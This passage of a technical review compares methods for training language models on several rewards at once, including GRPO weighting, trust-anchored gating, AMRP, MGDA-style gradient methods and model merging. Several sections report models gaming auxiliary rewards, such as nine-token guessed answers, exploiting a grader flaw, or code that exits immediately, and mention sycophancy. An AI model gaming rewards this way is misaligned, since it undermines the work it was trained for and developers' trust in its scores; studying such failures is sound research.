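A developer who cares nine times as much about correctness as about the auxiliary reward could use weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the model, this weighting would work if training followed the exact gradient of the average reward and the auxiliary weight was less than ρ times the primary weight. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can undo the effect of the weighting.

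If four answers to a hard problem are all wrong and one is short, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives them rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the short answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same with a weight of 0.001, or if the one answer had instead earned a full point for being the only correct one in the group. The weight matters only when at least one response in the group is correct. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time gets no correct answer in 66% of its groups of eight.

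Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be when no response can earn both rewards. Starting from a policy that gives worked solutions 85% of the time, GRPO keeps them at ρ = 0.5 if the auxiliary weight is below 0.52 times the primary weight. At ρ = 0.3, the limit is 0.21 times. At ρ = 0.2 or less, guesses replace them at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. Real training data mix easy and hard problems, so one weight may be safe for some prompts and useless for others.

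Giving an aim more weight in the reward can coincide with a worse result on that aim. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards for models that write formal descriptions of processes. A reward that gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax led to a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward function. The paper attributes this to the model's outputs collapsing into a narrow range. The failure affected a Llama model, but a Qwen model responded partly as intended, so it is not a general effect of large weights.

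### Tests on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on difficult mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and one auxiliary reward. In one experiment, the auxiliary reward was for responses shorter than 200 tokens. In another, it was for negative final answers, to imitate a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

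| Training reward | Pass@4, brevity | Average length in tokens, brevity | Pass@4, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

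With the brevity reward, every method except gating produced models that gave nine-token answers containing little more than a guessed number. These models still did better than the untrained one, whose responses averaged close to the 512-token limit and so were probably often cut off. Because of that improvement, this is not hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, but the models did much worse than one trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, summing the rewards made the model worse than it was before training.

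The minimum rule failed even though it gives no reward for short wrong answers. This is probably because it also gives no reward for correct answers of 200 tokens or more. Most of the model's worked solutions are that long, so they earn nothing, while a lucky guess earns the full reward.

Li and colleagues' Lagrangian run required at least half the responses to be brief. Once the model passed that level, the multiplier fell to 0 within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model still did not recover, presumably because by then it wrote so few worked solutions that training had almost none to reinforce. The experiment does not show what would happen if a developer instead set a minimum for correctness and maximised brevity.

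Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the 4-billion-parameter model from collapsing to negative answers, but not the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose pass@4 fell to 0.040. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but at every weight they tried, the model ended up giving almost 100% negative answers.

The same failure occurred in programming. Li and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for writing programs that passed tests and for writing programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program could meet. When they summed the two rewards, the model learned to write programs that exit immediately. Its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.593 for training on correctness alone and 0.585 with gating.

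Results on other models were less uniform. Qwen3-30B, trained on the sum of the correctness and negative-answer rewards, was about as accurate as with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to an accuracy of 0.044. With the brevity reward instead, its accuracy oscillated and ended at 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. Some Llama models learned to reason within a limit of 128 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the sum and the minimum kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, close to the 0.627 from gating. All three were well below the 0.766 from correctness alone.

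### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues' remedy pays for auxiliary aims only when a response satisfies the most trusted reward, which they call the *anchor*:

f = R_anchor × (1 + λ₁R₁ + … + λ_K R_K) / (1 + λ₁ + … + λ_K)

R₁ to R_K are the auxiliary rewards and the λs set their importance. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so brevity has no effect on the update.

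In the two-reward model, gating provably leads GRPO to the worked solution from any starting policy and for any positive λ, if ρ > 0 and η < 1. The value of λ also mattered little in practice. On the smaller Qwen model with the brevity reward, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ rose from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone and 0.119 for the sum.

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps. They measure each copy's per-token KL divergence from the starting model, KL(π || π₀), and choose the reward with the smallest divergence. They reason that a shortcut such as a nine-token guess is extremely rare in the starting model, so a policy that adopts it has a large divergence. On Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The method selected correctness in every experiment.

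The divergence is barely sensitive to the shortcut when its arguments are swapped. On Qwen3-4B, KL(π₀ || π) was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so selecting by this measure would have picked brevity.

A small divergence does not show that a reward is important, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A reward for writing in English would hardly change a model that already writes in English, so the method might choose that reward as the anchor, but an important aim may require a large change in behaviour. Developers who train on mathematics already know that correctness comes first, so they can use the gate without the selection step.

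Gating also requires one aim that clearly has priority, and Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary aims to future work. Their proofs cover two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and their auxiliary rewards were artificial. In a case like GPT-4o's, a developer could count user approval only for answers that pass a check for sycophancy, but would first need a reliable one.

### What these results say about KL penalties

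Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main experiments, including those with gating, so their results show how the sum behaves when only clipping restrains the policy.

They did add a penalty for moving away from the starting model in two versions of the sum. With β = 0.01, Qwen3-4B collapsed as before, with single-attempt accuracy of 0.203 for brevity and 0.020 for negative answers. With β = 1, it avoided the shortcuts but barely learned, with accuracy rising only from 0.049 to 0.054 for brevity and from 0.048 to 0.051 for negative answers. They did not test any value in between.

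The gap between β = 0.01 and β = 1 probably includes the most informative values. A divergence of 4.18 per token adds up to about 38 over a nine-token answer, so the penalty for the shortcut is roughly 0.4 with β = 0.01 and 38 with β = 1. The combined reward is at most 1 before GRPO rescales it. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty would be about 1.5. The experiment doesn't rule out that a penalty of intermediate strength would be useful, or that a penalty towards a different reference would be, such as a model that already writes short, correct solutions.

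### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues observed a similar collapse with less artificial rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights for correct answers, a required format and length. The length reward was generous, with full credit for up to 2,800 tokens and none from 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40, the model shifted towards short, properly formatted wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the combined format and length score rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2, which raised the total reward from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3.

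Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Each weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

- **Shortfall** is larger for a reward whose average is below that of the others. By default it is log(1 + e^(5d)), where d is the average of all the rewards minus the average of this one.
- **Volatility** is 1 plus the reward's standard deviation divided by its average.
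- **Progress** is larger for a reward that is stagnant or falling. By default it is log(1 + e^(−5c)), where c is the latest change in the reward's moving average.

AMRP then scales the weights to average 1. Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, format and length each average 0.94, and none of them is changing. If we treat all three as yes-or-no scores, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.07 each. A short, properly formatted wrong answer would get a reward of 0.13 instead of 2.

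The table shows average scores over three mathematics benchmarks, out of 100.

| Model and weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, untrained | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

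On Qwen, AMRP raised accuracy above its starting level, but format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, so more responses reach the token limit before closing the required tags. Equal weights also gave a higher average across the three scores (75.4 against 66.8), so AMRP's result on Qwen is better only for a developer who cares more about accuracy. On DeepSeek-Math, AMRP improved accuracy with almost no loss on format or length.

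The training algorithm accounts for much of the difference on Qwen. With equal weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. AMRP raised accuracy to 57.2 under GDPO and 57.8 under PPO. These results are mostly from single runs, and the listed training settings do not include a KL coefficient, so small differences are weak evidence.

GDPO was relatively successful, while MO-GRPO collapsed in Li and colleagues' results despite using nearly the same normalisation. Li and colleagues' two-reward model suggests an explanation. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can keep a policy that already favours worked solutions if more than about 18% of responses can earn both rewards. A correct solution can easily fit within 2,800 tokens, but much less easily within 200.

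AMRP also helped when Yuan and colleagues rewarded answers for correctness and for citing their sources. With equal weights, one response cited the right document and described a government department fluently but never named the person the question asked for. On Llama-3.1-8B, AMRP raised average correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. AMRP improved the overall average by less than one point when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores that came from a single reward model and tended to rise together.

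AMRP gives more weight to whichever reward is low, unstable or stagnant, which in these mathematics experiments was accuracy. If the lagging reward were for humour, the same rule would move weight from accuracy to humour. Developers can multiply the weights by fixed priorities of their own. Giving accuracy twice the priority of format and length produced an accuracy of 60.2 on Qwen, about the same as with equal priorities. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method does not check whether the rewards are valid, so a biased reward that lags behind the others would also gain weight.

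## What happens when the aims conflict

AMRP changes the weights during training, but at every step it still maximises a weighted sum. For some sets of policies, no weights, fixed or changing, can reach some of the best trade-offs between conflicting aims. This limit does not apply to the set of all policies, because a policy can choose between responses at random. The limit is a common objection to weighted sums. According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, a weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex regions of the Pareto front".

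### Three answers to a question about tax

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for help to lower their taxes. Suggesting tax evasion is helpful but harmful, while suggesting a move to a lower-tax country is harmless but unrealistic for most people. The table adds a third answer and invented scores from 0 to 1. In this section, A, B and C refer to these answers, not to the ones about the dog.

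| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains how to hide income | 1 | 0 |
| B: suggests moving abroad | 0 | 1 |
| C: suggests a legally doubtful scheme that saves a little | 0.4 | 0.4 |

None of the three dominates another. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so A or B always scores higher than C.

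However, a policy that gives A and B half the time each averages 0.5 on both aims, which is better than C. If policies can mix answers, "always give C" is not on the Pareto front, and optimising the weighted sum correctly rules it out.

### Why weights can reach every point on the front

The argument works for any number of responses and aims:

1. The average score on aim i is the sum of π(y|x) × rᵢ(x, y) over all responses, so it is linear in the policy's probabilities.
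2. If one policy has average scores u and another has v, following the first with probability t and the second otherwise gives average scores of tu + (1 − t)v.
3. The set of achievable average scores therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which is what it means for the set to be *convex*.
4. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, a line (or a plane, with three aims) passes through any Pareto-optimal point with the whole set on one side. Its slope gives non-negative weights under which no policy scores higher than that point.

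The mixture in step 2 is a valid language model, because any distribution over whole responses can be written as a product of token probabilities.

The result also holds for tasks with many steps. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) writes the weighted sum as a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and action. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the proof that the achievable set is convex to earlier work on a method called CAPQL. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses only weighted sums and notes that they recover the full front when it is convex.

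*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that the policies weighted sums find are enough unless developers both rule out randomness and judge the average scores by a nonlinear rule, a condition that the common objection to weighted sums omits. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) likewise notes that, when random choice is allowed, mixtures of those policies are enough for any rule that rewards higher averages.

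### How the KL penalty settles ties

A policy can be optimal for some setting of the weights even though no setting selects it over the others. As in the constraint example without a KL penalty, all mixtures of the two best answers tie at one setting, here equal weights, and any other weights lead to a policy that always gives A or always gives B. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weights can give poor control even when they cover the whole front.

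A KL penalty removes the ties, because the closed-form solution gives exactly one optimal policy for each set of weights. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under equal weights gives A 42% of the time, B 42% and C 16%. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.6 changes these shares to 79% for A and 11% each for B and C.

These policies fall slightly short of the front for the two rewards alone. With equal weights, the average on each aim is 0.48 instead of 0.5. But no policy can raise either average without lowering the other or moving further from the reference.

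A smaller β brings the averages closer to the front but makes the weights harder to use. With β = 0.01, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the odds of A against B from about 1 to 7 to about 7 to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that with a weak penalty, the policy concentrates on the best response for its own weights and does worse if someone later judges it by different ones.

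Qiu and colleagues propose replacing the sum with *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each aim. If the policy gives A with probability a and B otherwise, the shortfalls are 1 − a for helpfulness and a for harmlessness. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the optimal policy gives A 70% of the time, so it mixes the two responses in proportion to the weights even without a KL penalty.

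### Models that cannot represent every mixture

The convexity argument assumes that training can produce any distribution over responses. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each "a" or "b", and must write "a" with the same probability p each time. The response "aa" scores (1, 0), "bb" scores (0, 1), and the other two responses score (0, 0). The average scores are p² and (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 both are 0.25, below the 0.5 that an even mixture of "aa" and "bb" would achieve.

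Every value of p is Pareto-optimal within this family, because raising one average lowers the other. But a weighted sum of p² and (1 − p)² is always largest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no choice of weights gives a value in between, and the common objection is correct for this model. A real network is far more flexible, but its responses also share parameters, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* bases its case partly on the non-convex relationship between parameters and scores.

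Removing randomness has a similar effect. If developers always use the model's most likely response, the answer to the tax question must be A, B or C, and no weighted sum selects C. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies in this setting. Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights selects C because its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for A and B.

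Training can also fail to find the best policy for a given set of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that runs with different weights may end in similar local maxima, because each run is separate. They instead train several policies together to maximise the area that their scores cover. Two policies scoring (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) cover an area of 0.39, while two identical policies at (0.6, 0.6) cover 0.36, so this objective rewards variety. The user then chooses among the finished policies without having to state weights.

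### When every answer must serve both aims

The even mixture of A and B has higher average scores than C, but everyone who asks gets either instructions for tax evasion or useless advice. Only C serves both aims to some degree in a single answer. A developer who cares about individual answers needs a rule that is not linear in each response's scores.

The minimum rule gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 0.4. With β = 0.1 and the same reference as before, the optimal policy gives C 96% of the time, compared with 16% under the equal-weight sum. The contrast is starker in GRPO. In a group with one of each answer, the sum gives A and B advantages of +0.71 each and C an advantage of −1.41, although C's total is only slightly lower. The minimum reverses the signs, giving A and B −0.71 each and C +1.41.

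The minimum must apply to each response's scores before averaging. Taking the minimum of a policy's average scores instead would again favour the even mixture of A and B, by 0.5 to 0.4. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies this second version, where the scores are a policy's average returns under several possible models of its environment.

Many developers would still reject C. If 0.4 is too low for harmlessness, a threshold applied to every response would leave only B. If C scored 0.6 on both aims, maximising the weighted sum would also select it. This method rules out a compromise only when some mixture of other answers has a higher weighted total.

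### Conflict between gradients

Aims can also conflict during training. The gradients of two aims conflict when their inner product is negative, so a small step along either gradient makes the other aim worse.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 0) for the first aim and (−1, 1) for the second. Their inner product is −4, so the gradients conflict. A small update using their equal-weight average, (1.5, 0.5), improves the first aim but harms the second.

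The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri proposed in 2012, computes an update that improves both aims, if one exists. It chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the shortest length is zero, the model is *Pareto stationary*, and no direction improves every aim to first order. Otherwise, the combined gradient improves them all. In the example, the weights are 0.23 and 0.77.

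The table shows how quickly each aim improves when every update has the same length. The last two rows show versions of GAPO, the gradient method that Li and colleagues compared with Safe RLHF.

| Update | First aim | Second aim |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.79 | −0.63 |
| MGDA | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 2.22 | 0.28 |

MGDA avoids harming the second aim but gives up most of the progress on the first. It also does not let the developer choose the balance between them. *SURF* (2026) notes that such methods typically return one Pareto-stationary solution per run, rather than a solution for a chosen preference. Pareto stationarity is only a necessary condition for Pareto optimality, so training may stop at a point that a distant policy dominates.

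### PAMA and the cost of separate gradients

MGDA needs a full gradient for every aim and the inner product of every pair. With ten aims and 10 billion parameters, that is about a trillion operations per update. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, reduce this to about ten operations with a method called PAMA:

1. They calculate an advantage for each aim and set negative advantages to zero.
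2. They show that the length of the combined gradient is at most the size of the weighted advantage times a factor that is the same for all aims.
3. They minimise the weighted advantage instead of the gradient. The solution is the smallest of the advantages.

A response with advantages of 0.7 and 0.2 therefore gets 0.2, and one with 0.7 and −0.1 gets 0. PAMA comes close to using the smallest advantage and training only on responses that do better than expected on every aim. The ten operations cover only the choice of weights, so training still has to compute one gradient for the whole model, as ordinary PPO does.

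He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but the proof relies on discarding negative advantages. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give A, B or a worthless answer that scores (0, 0). A and B each score below average on one aim, and the worthless answer scores below average on both. If PAMA applies its formula to each response separately, every advantage is zero and training stops, even though moving probability from the worthless answer equally to A and B would improve both aims.

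They compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, a cheaper approximation of MGDA. The table gives average rewards on test prompts.

| Model and reward | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

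PAMA clearly did better on GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters and wrote film reviews in this test. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PAMA had the best harmlessness score and the worst length score, although He and Maghsudi conclude that it optimises both aims effectively. None of the three methods dominates another on that model, and its results come from a single random seed. A reward for writing as much as possible is also a poor substitute for an aim that users have.

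### Rescaling the gradients

Li and colleagues developed GAPO to correct an imbalance in MGDA. When gradients differ greatly in length, the shortest one largely determines the update. A short gradient often belongs to an aim that has almost finished improving, so MGDA can neglect the aim that still has the most to gain. GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to the power p before looking for the shortest combination. Each aim then improves in proportion to its gradient's original length raised to the power p, as the table of updates shows.

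In the comparison with Safe RLHF, GAPO used p = 1 and scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness. On the same prompts, it scored 7.67 and 6.81 with p = 2, and plain MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94. The rescaling therefore raised harmlessness without reducing helpfulness. Training on the helpfulness reward alone gave scores of 9.52 and −11.77, while training on the harmlessness reward alone gave −7.21 and 13.05. All these scores come from the reward models used in training, but GPT-4o also preferred GAPO with p = 1 to Safe RLHF.

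That comparison did not include a fixed weighted sum of rewards, but Li and colleagues tested one against P-GAPO, a variant that scales every gradient to length 1 and adds them using weights that express the user's preferences. P-GAPO generally did better than the weighted sum of rewards when the weight of helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO is itself a weighted sum whose effective weights change as the gradients do, so this result is stronger evidence for better scaling than for abandoning weighted sums.

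To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated a separate gradient for each aim only in the model's last layer. Two aims could agree there but conflict in earlier layers, so the guarantee that every aim improves might not hold for the whole network.

### Conflicting preferences without reward models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to DPO. Its method, RACO, needs no reward models. Each aim has its own preference labels, DPO loss and a weight set by the user.

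RACO starts from the weighted average of the gradients and adds a correction towards the aims that this average would serve worst. A radius, c, sets the correction's length as a fraction of the average's. In the two-parameter example with equal weights, c = 0.4 reduces the harm to the second aim from 0.63 to 0.07, and c = 0.7 turns it into a gain of 0.38.

The correction can overshoot and favour an aim that the user cares little about. RACO therefore caps each aim's weight in the correction at the user's weight for it. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap lowers the correction's second weight to 0.2, so the correction now gives more weight to the first aim.

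Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which RACO converges is a critical point of the weighted loss, so it satisfies the same first-order condition as a solution found by ordinary weighted training. RACO can still reach a better critical point, because a neural network's loss has many, but it does not reach a kind of trade-off that weighted training cannot.

The researchers first trained models to write summaries that were both good and short, using 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of pairs, annotators preferred the longer summary, so the quality and brevity labels were opposite. The researchers measured success on each aim by a function of the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected summaries. For a pair with opposite labels, the two measures add up to 1, so any joint improvement must come from the other pairs. RACO nevertheless improved both measures on Qwen3-4B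 at unequal weights, while the two other reward-free methods generally improved the favoured aim but worsened the other. Across five weightings, RACO had the best trade-off front on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The results on safety were more mixed. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's responses against those of the other two methods on four models, giving priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of comparisons. At weights of 0.2 and 0.5, it lost to some competitors, winning only 43.4% in one case. Chen and colleagues explain that the other methods became more harmless at these weights by giving up much more helpfulness. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, so the narrower differences are weak evidence.

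### Steadying the weights

MGDA's weights can change sharply when the gradients change slightly. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in federated learning, where clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the parameters. If each client runs MGDA on its own noisy gradients, the clients may compute different weights and pull the shared model in different directions.

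Suppose two aims have gradients in the same direction, with lengths 1.00 and 1.02 on one client and 1.02 and 1.00 on another. Without a penalty, each client puts all its weight on the shorter gradient, so the two clients end up with opposite weights. FIRM adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 on the first client and 0.4 and 0.6 on the second. The disagreement would do little harm here because the gradients are almost the same, but it does more harm when the gradients point in different directions.

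FIRM's penalty acts on the weights of the aims, not on the policy, so FIRM is a form of aggregation. As the penalty grows, the weights approach equal values and MGDA approaches an ordinary average of the gradients.

A developer can also use the penalty to express a preference by dividing each squared weight by a preference value, pᵢ. If the penalty dominates, the weights become proportional to these values, so preferences of 3 and 1 lead to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the gradients dominate, the method behaves like MGDA again and the preferences have little effect on the weights.

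Nourzad and colleagues used FIRM to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a test with two clients, the clients' weights for the two aims diverged without regularisation, helpfulness levelled off near 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and harmlessness stayed low. Regularisation kept the weights close together and gave a better trade-off. With eight clients, FIRM reached higher helpfulness than a method in which the server chooses one set of weights for everyone, with similar harmlessness. Each client in FIRM also sends one set of parameters instead of one gradient per aim. Changing the preference values moved the final model along the trade-off as intended.

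### How developers notice a conflict

With aggregation, conflicting aims produce scores that move in opposite directions, and developers can tell which aims are involved. They can count the preference pairs with opposite labels, as Chen and colleagues did, or measure the inner products of the gradients. They can then change the weights, either by retraining or with methods that adjust the balance after training.

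When aims conflict in a method with several reference policies, the policies assign different probabilities to the same response. The table shows two pairs of reference policies for the tax question. Each policy in the trained pair is the exact optimum for one of the two scores, starting from equal probabilities with a penalty of 0.1. The probabilities in the borrowed pair are invented.

| Policy | A | B | C |
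|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 99.7% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| Trained for harmlessness | 0.005% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Geometric mixture of the trained pair | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Borrowed, helpful | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% |
| Borrowed, harmless | 0.1% | 80% | 19.9% |
| Geometric mixture of the borrowed pair | 11% | 11% | 78% |

The trained pair gives the same policy as the equal-weight sum with β = 0.1, as expected from the identity between the two approaches. The borrowed pair favours C, the only answer that is plausible under both models. A geometric mixture can therefore select a compromise that no weighted sum of these scores would rank first, but only if the references already give that compromise enough probability.

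The term −log F(x) from the derivation of the geometric mixture measures how much the references disagree. It is 4.1 for the trained pair and 1.4 for the borrowed pair. With equal shares, F(x) is the average of √(π₂/π₁) over responses from the first reference, so developers can estimate it by sampling. When responses are long, however, a few rare ones may dominate the estimate.

Few experiments use reference models that disagree about aims. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, whose method DAR penalises distance from a mixture of the starting model and the current policy. They varied the penalty's strength and found that DAR achieved higher reward at lower divergence than its competitors on all three datasets. But they measured DAR's divergence from both references rather than from the starting model alone, so the divergence values are not strictly comparable across methods.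 The two references differ only in how far training has progressed.

Two reference models may disagree strongly because one is safer or because one begins every answer with a greeting, and the size of the disagreement doesn't show which. Developers can find the cause by reading both models' answers to the prompts where they disagree most.

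## Training one model per aim and merging them, compared with mixed rewards

Instead of training one model on all the rewards, a developer can train one model per aim and merge them. The tax example shows why this could work, since the geometric mixture of a policy trained for helpfulness and one trained for harmlessness was the same policy that training on the equal-weight sum of their rewards would produce. Real models only approximate these optimal policies, so experiments are needed to measure how much merging loses.

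Developers can average the models' parameters, mix their probabilities while writing each response, or train a new model to imitate them all.

### Averaging parameters

In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one starting model, each on its own reward, and took a weighted average of their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_K θ_K

The result is a single model of ordinary size, and developers can change the weights without any further training.

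If a policy's parameters were the log-probabilities of its responses, this average would give the geometric mixture exactly. In a neural network, however, parameters also multiply each other. Suppose the log-odds of a response equal a × b, and both parameters start at 1. Training changes a to 3 in one copy and b to 3 in the other, so both copies have log-odds of 3. The averaged model has a = b = 2 and therefore log-odds of 4, while the geometric mixture would have log-odds of 3.

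*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, to first order, combining models' parameters adds their implicit rewards. The approximation is therefore most accurate when training has changed the parameters little.

### Mixing probabilities during decoding

Shi and colleagues avoid this approximation with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the models' outputs instead of their parameters. The derivation uses the closed-form solution again:

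1. If each policy π_i is the optimum for its reward r_i, with the same π₀ and β, then exp(r_i/β) is proportional to π_i/π₀.
2. The optimal policy for the weighted sum is proportional to π₀ × exp(w₁r₁/β) × … × exp(w_K r_K/β).
3. Substituting the ratios gives π₀ × (π₁/π₀)^w₁ × … × (π_K/π₀)^w_K. If the weights add up to 1, the factors of π₀ cancel and leave π₁^w₁ × … × π_K^w_K.

This is the geometric mixture, with the reward weights as exponents. Normalising it over every possible response is infeasible, so MOD applies the weights to the next-token probabilities.

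Mixing policies token by token can give a different result from mixing whole responses. Suppose two policies each begin with "a" or "b" with equal probability. After "a", they continue identically. After "b", one continues with "c" 90% of the time and "d" 10%, and the other does the reverse. Mixing whole responses with equal weights gives the response that starts with "a" a probability of 62.5%, because the policies match on every token of it. Mixing token by token leaves it at 50%, because the policies disagree only after the first token.

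Shi and colleagues reported that their method earned a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter merging when they gave three aims equal weight. However, their method requires every model to process every token during use.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

The third way ends with one ordinary model and does not rely on averaging parameters. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi uses, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD):

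1. Developers fine-tune a base model on example answers from every domain.
2. They train a copy of this model on each domain by reinforcement learning. These copies are the teachers.
3. A student, which starts from the same fine-tuned model, writes a response to each prompt. A router sends the response to the teacher for that domain, which calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
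4. Each token y_t in the response receives the reward log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t), and the update raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly.

The table shows one position in an answer about the neighbour's dog, with invented probabilities. For simplicity, "anything else" counts as a single token.

| Next token | Student | Safety-tuned teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sedative's name | 20% | 1% | −3.00 |
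| "earplugs" | 30% | 45% | +0.41 |
| Anything else | 50% | 54% | +0.08 |

The average reward over the student's own choices is −0.44, which is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at that position. Maximising these rewards therefore minimises the divergence. The third stage uses no reward for correctness or safety. The aims enter only through the teachers, so MOPD is a purely regularisation-based approach.

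Ma and colleagues limit each reward to between −5 and 5. A token therefore receives the same penalty whether its probability is 150 times or a million times lower under the teacher than under the student.

A penalty with several references compares every response with all of them, but MOPD usually compares each response with only one teacher. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers have used MOPD, and notes that most implementations choose the teacher by the prompt's domain label. A mathematics problem goes to the mathematics teacher, for example, so two aims seldom apply to the same prompt. In principle, the student could match every teacher exactly without any trade-off.

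Even with correct routing, the result can be unbalanced. *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out that when the loss is summed over tokens, each domain's influence depends on its number of tokens, not its number of prompts. If half the prompts lead to 8,000-token proofs and half to 200-token safety answers, the proofs supply 98% of the tokens. Ma and colleagues remove this effect by averaging the loss within each response.

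### A direct comparison with mixed training

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with four alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. All methods started from the same fine-tuned model. The table shows how much of the specialist teachers' improvement each merged or jointly trained model achieved.

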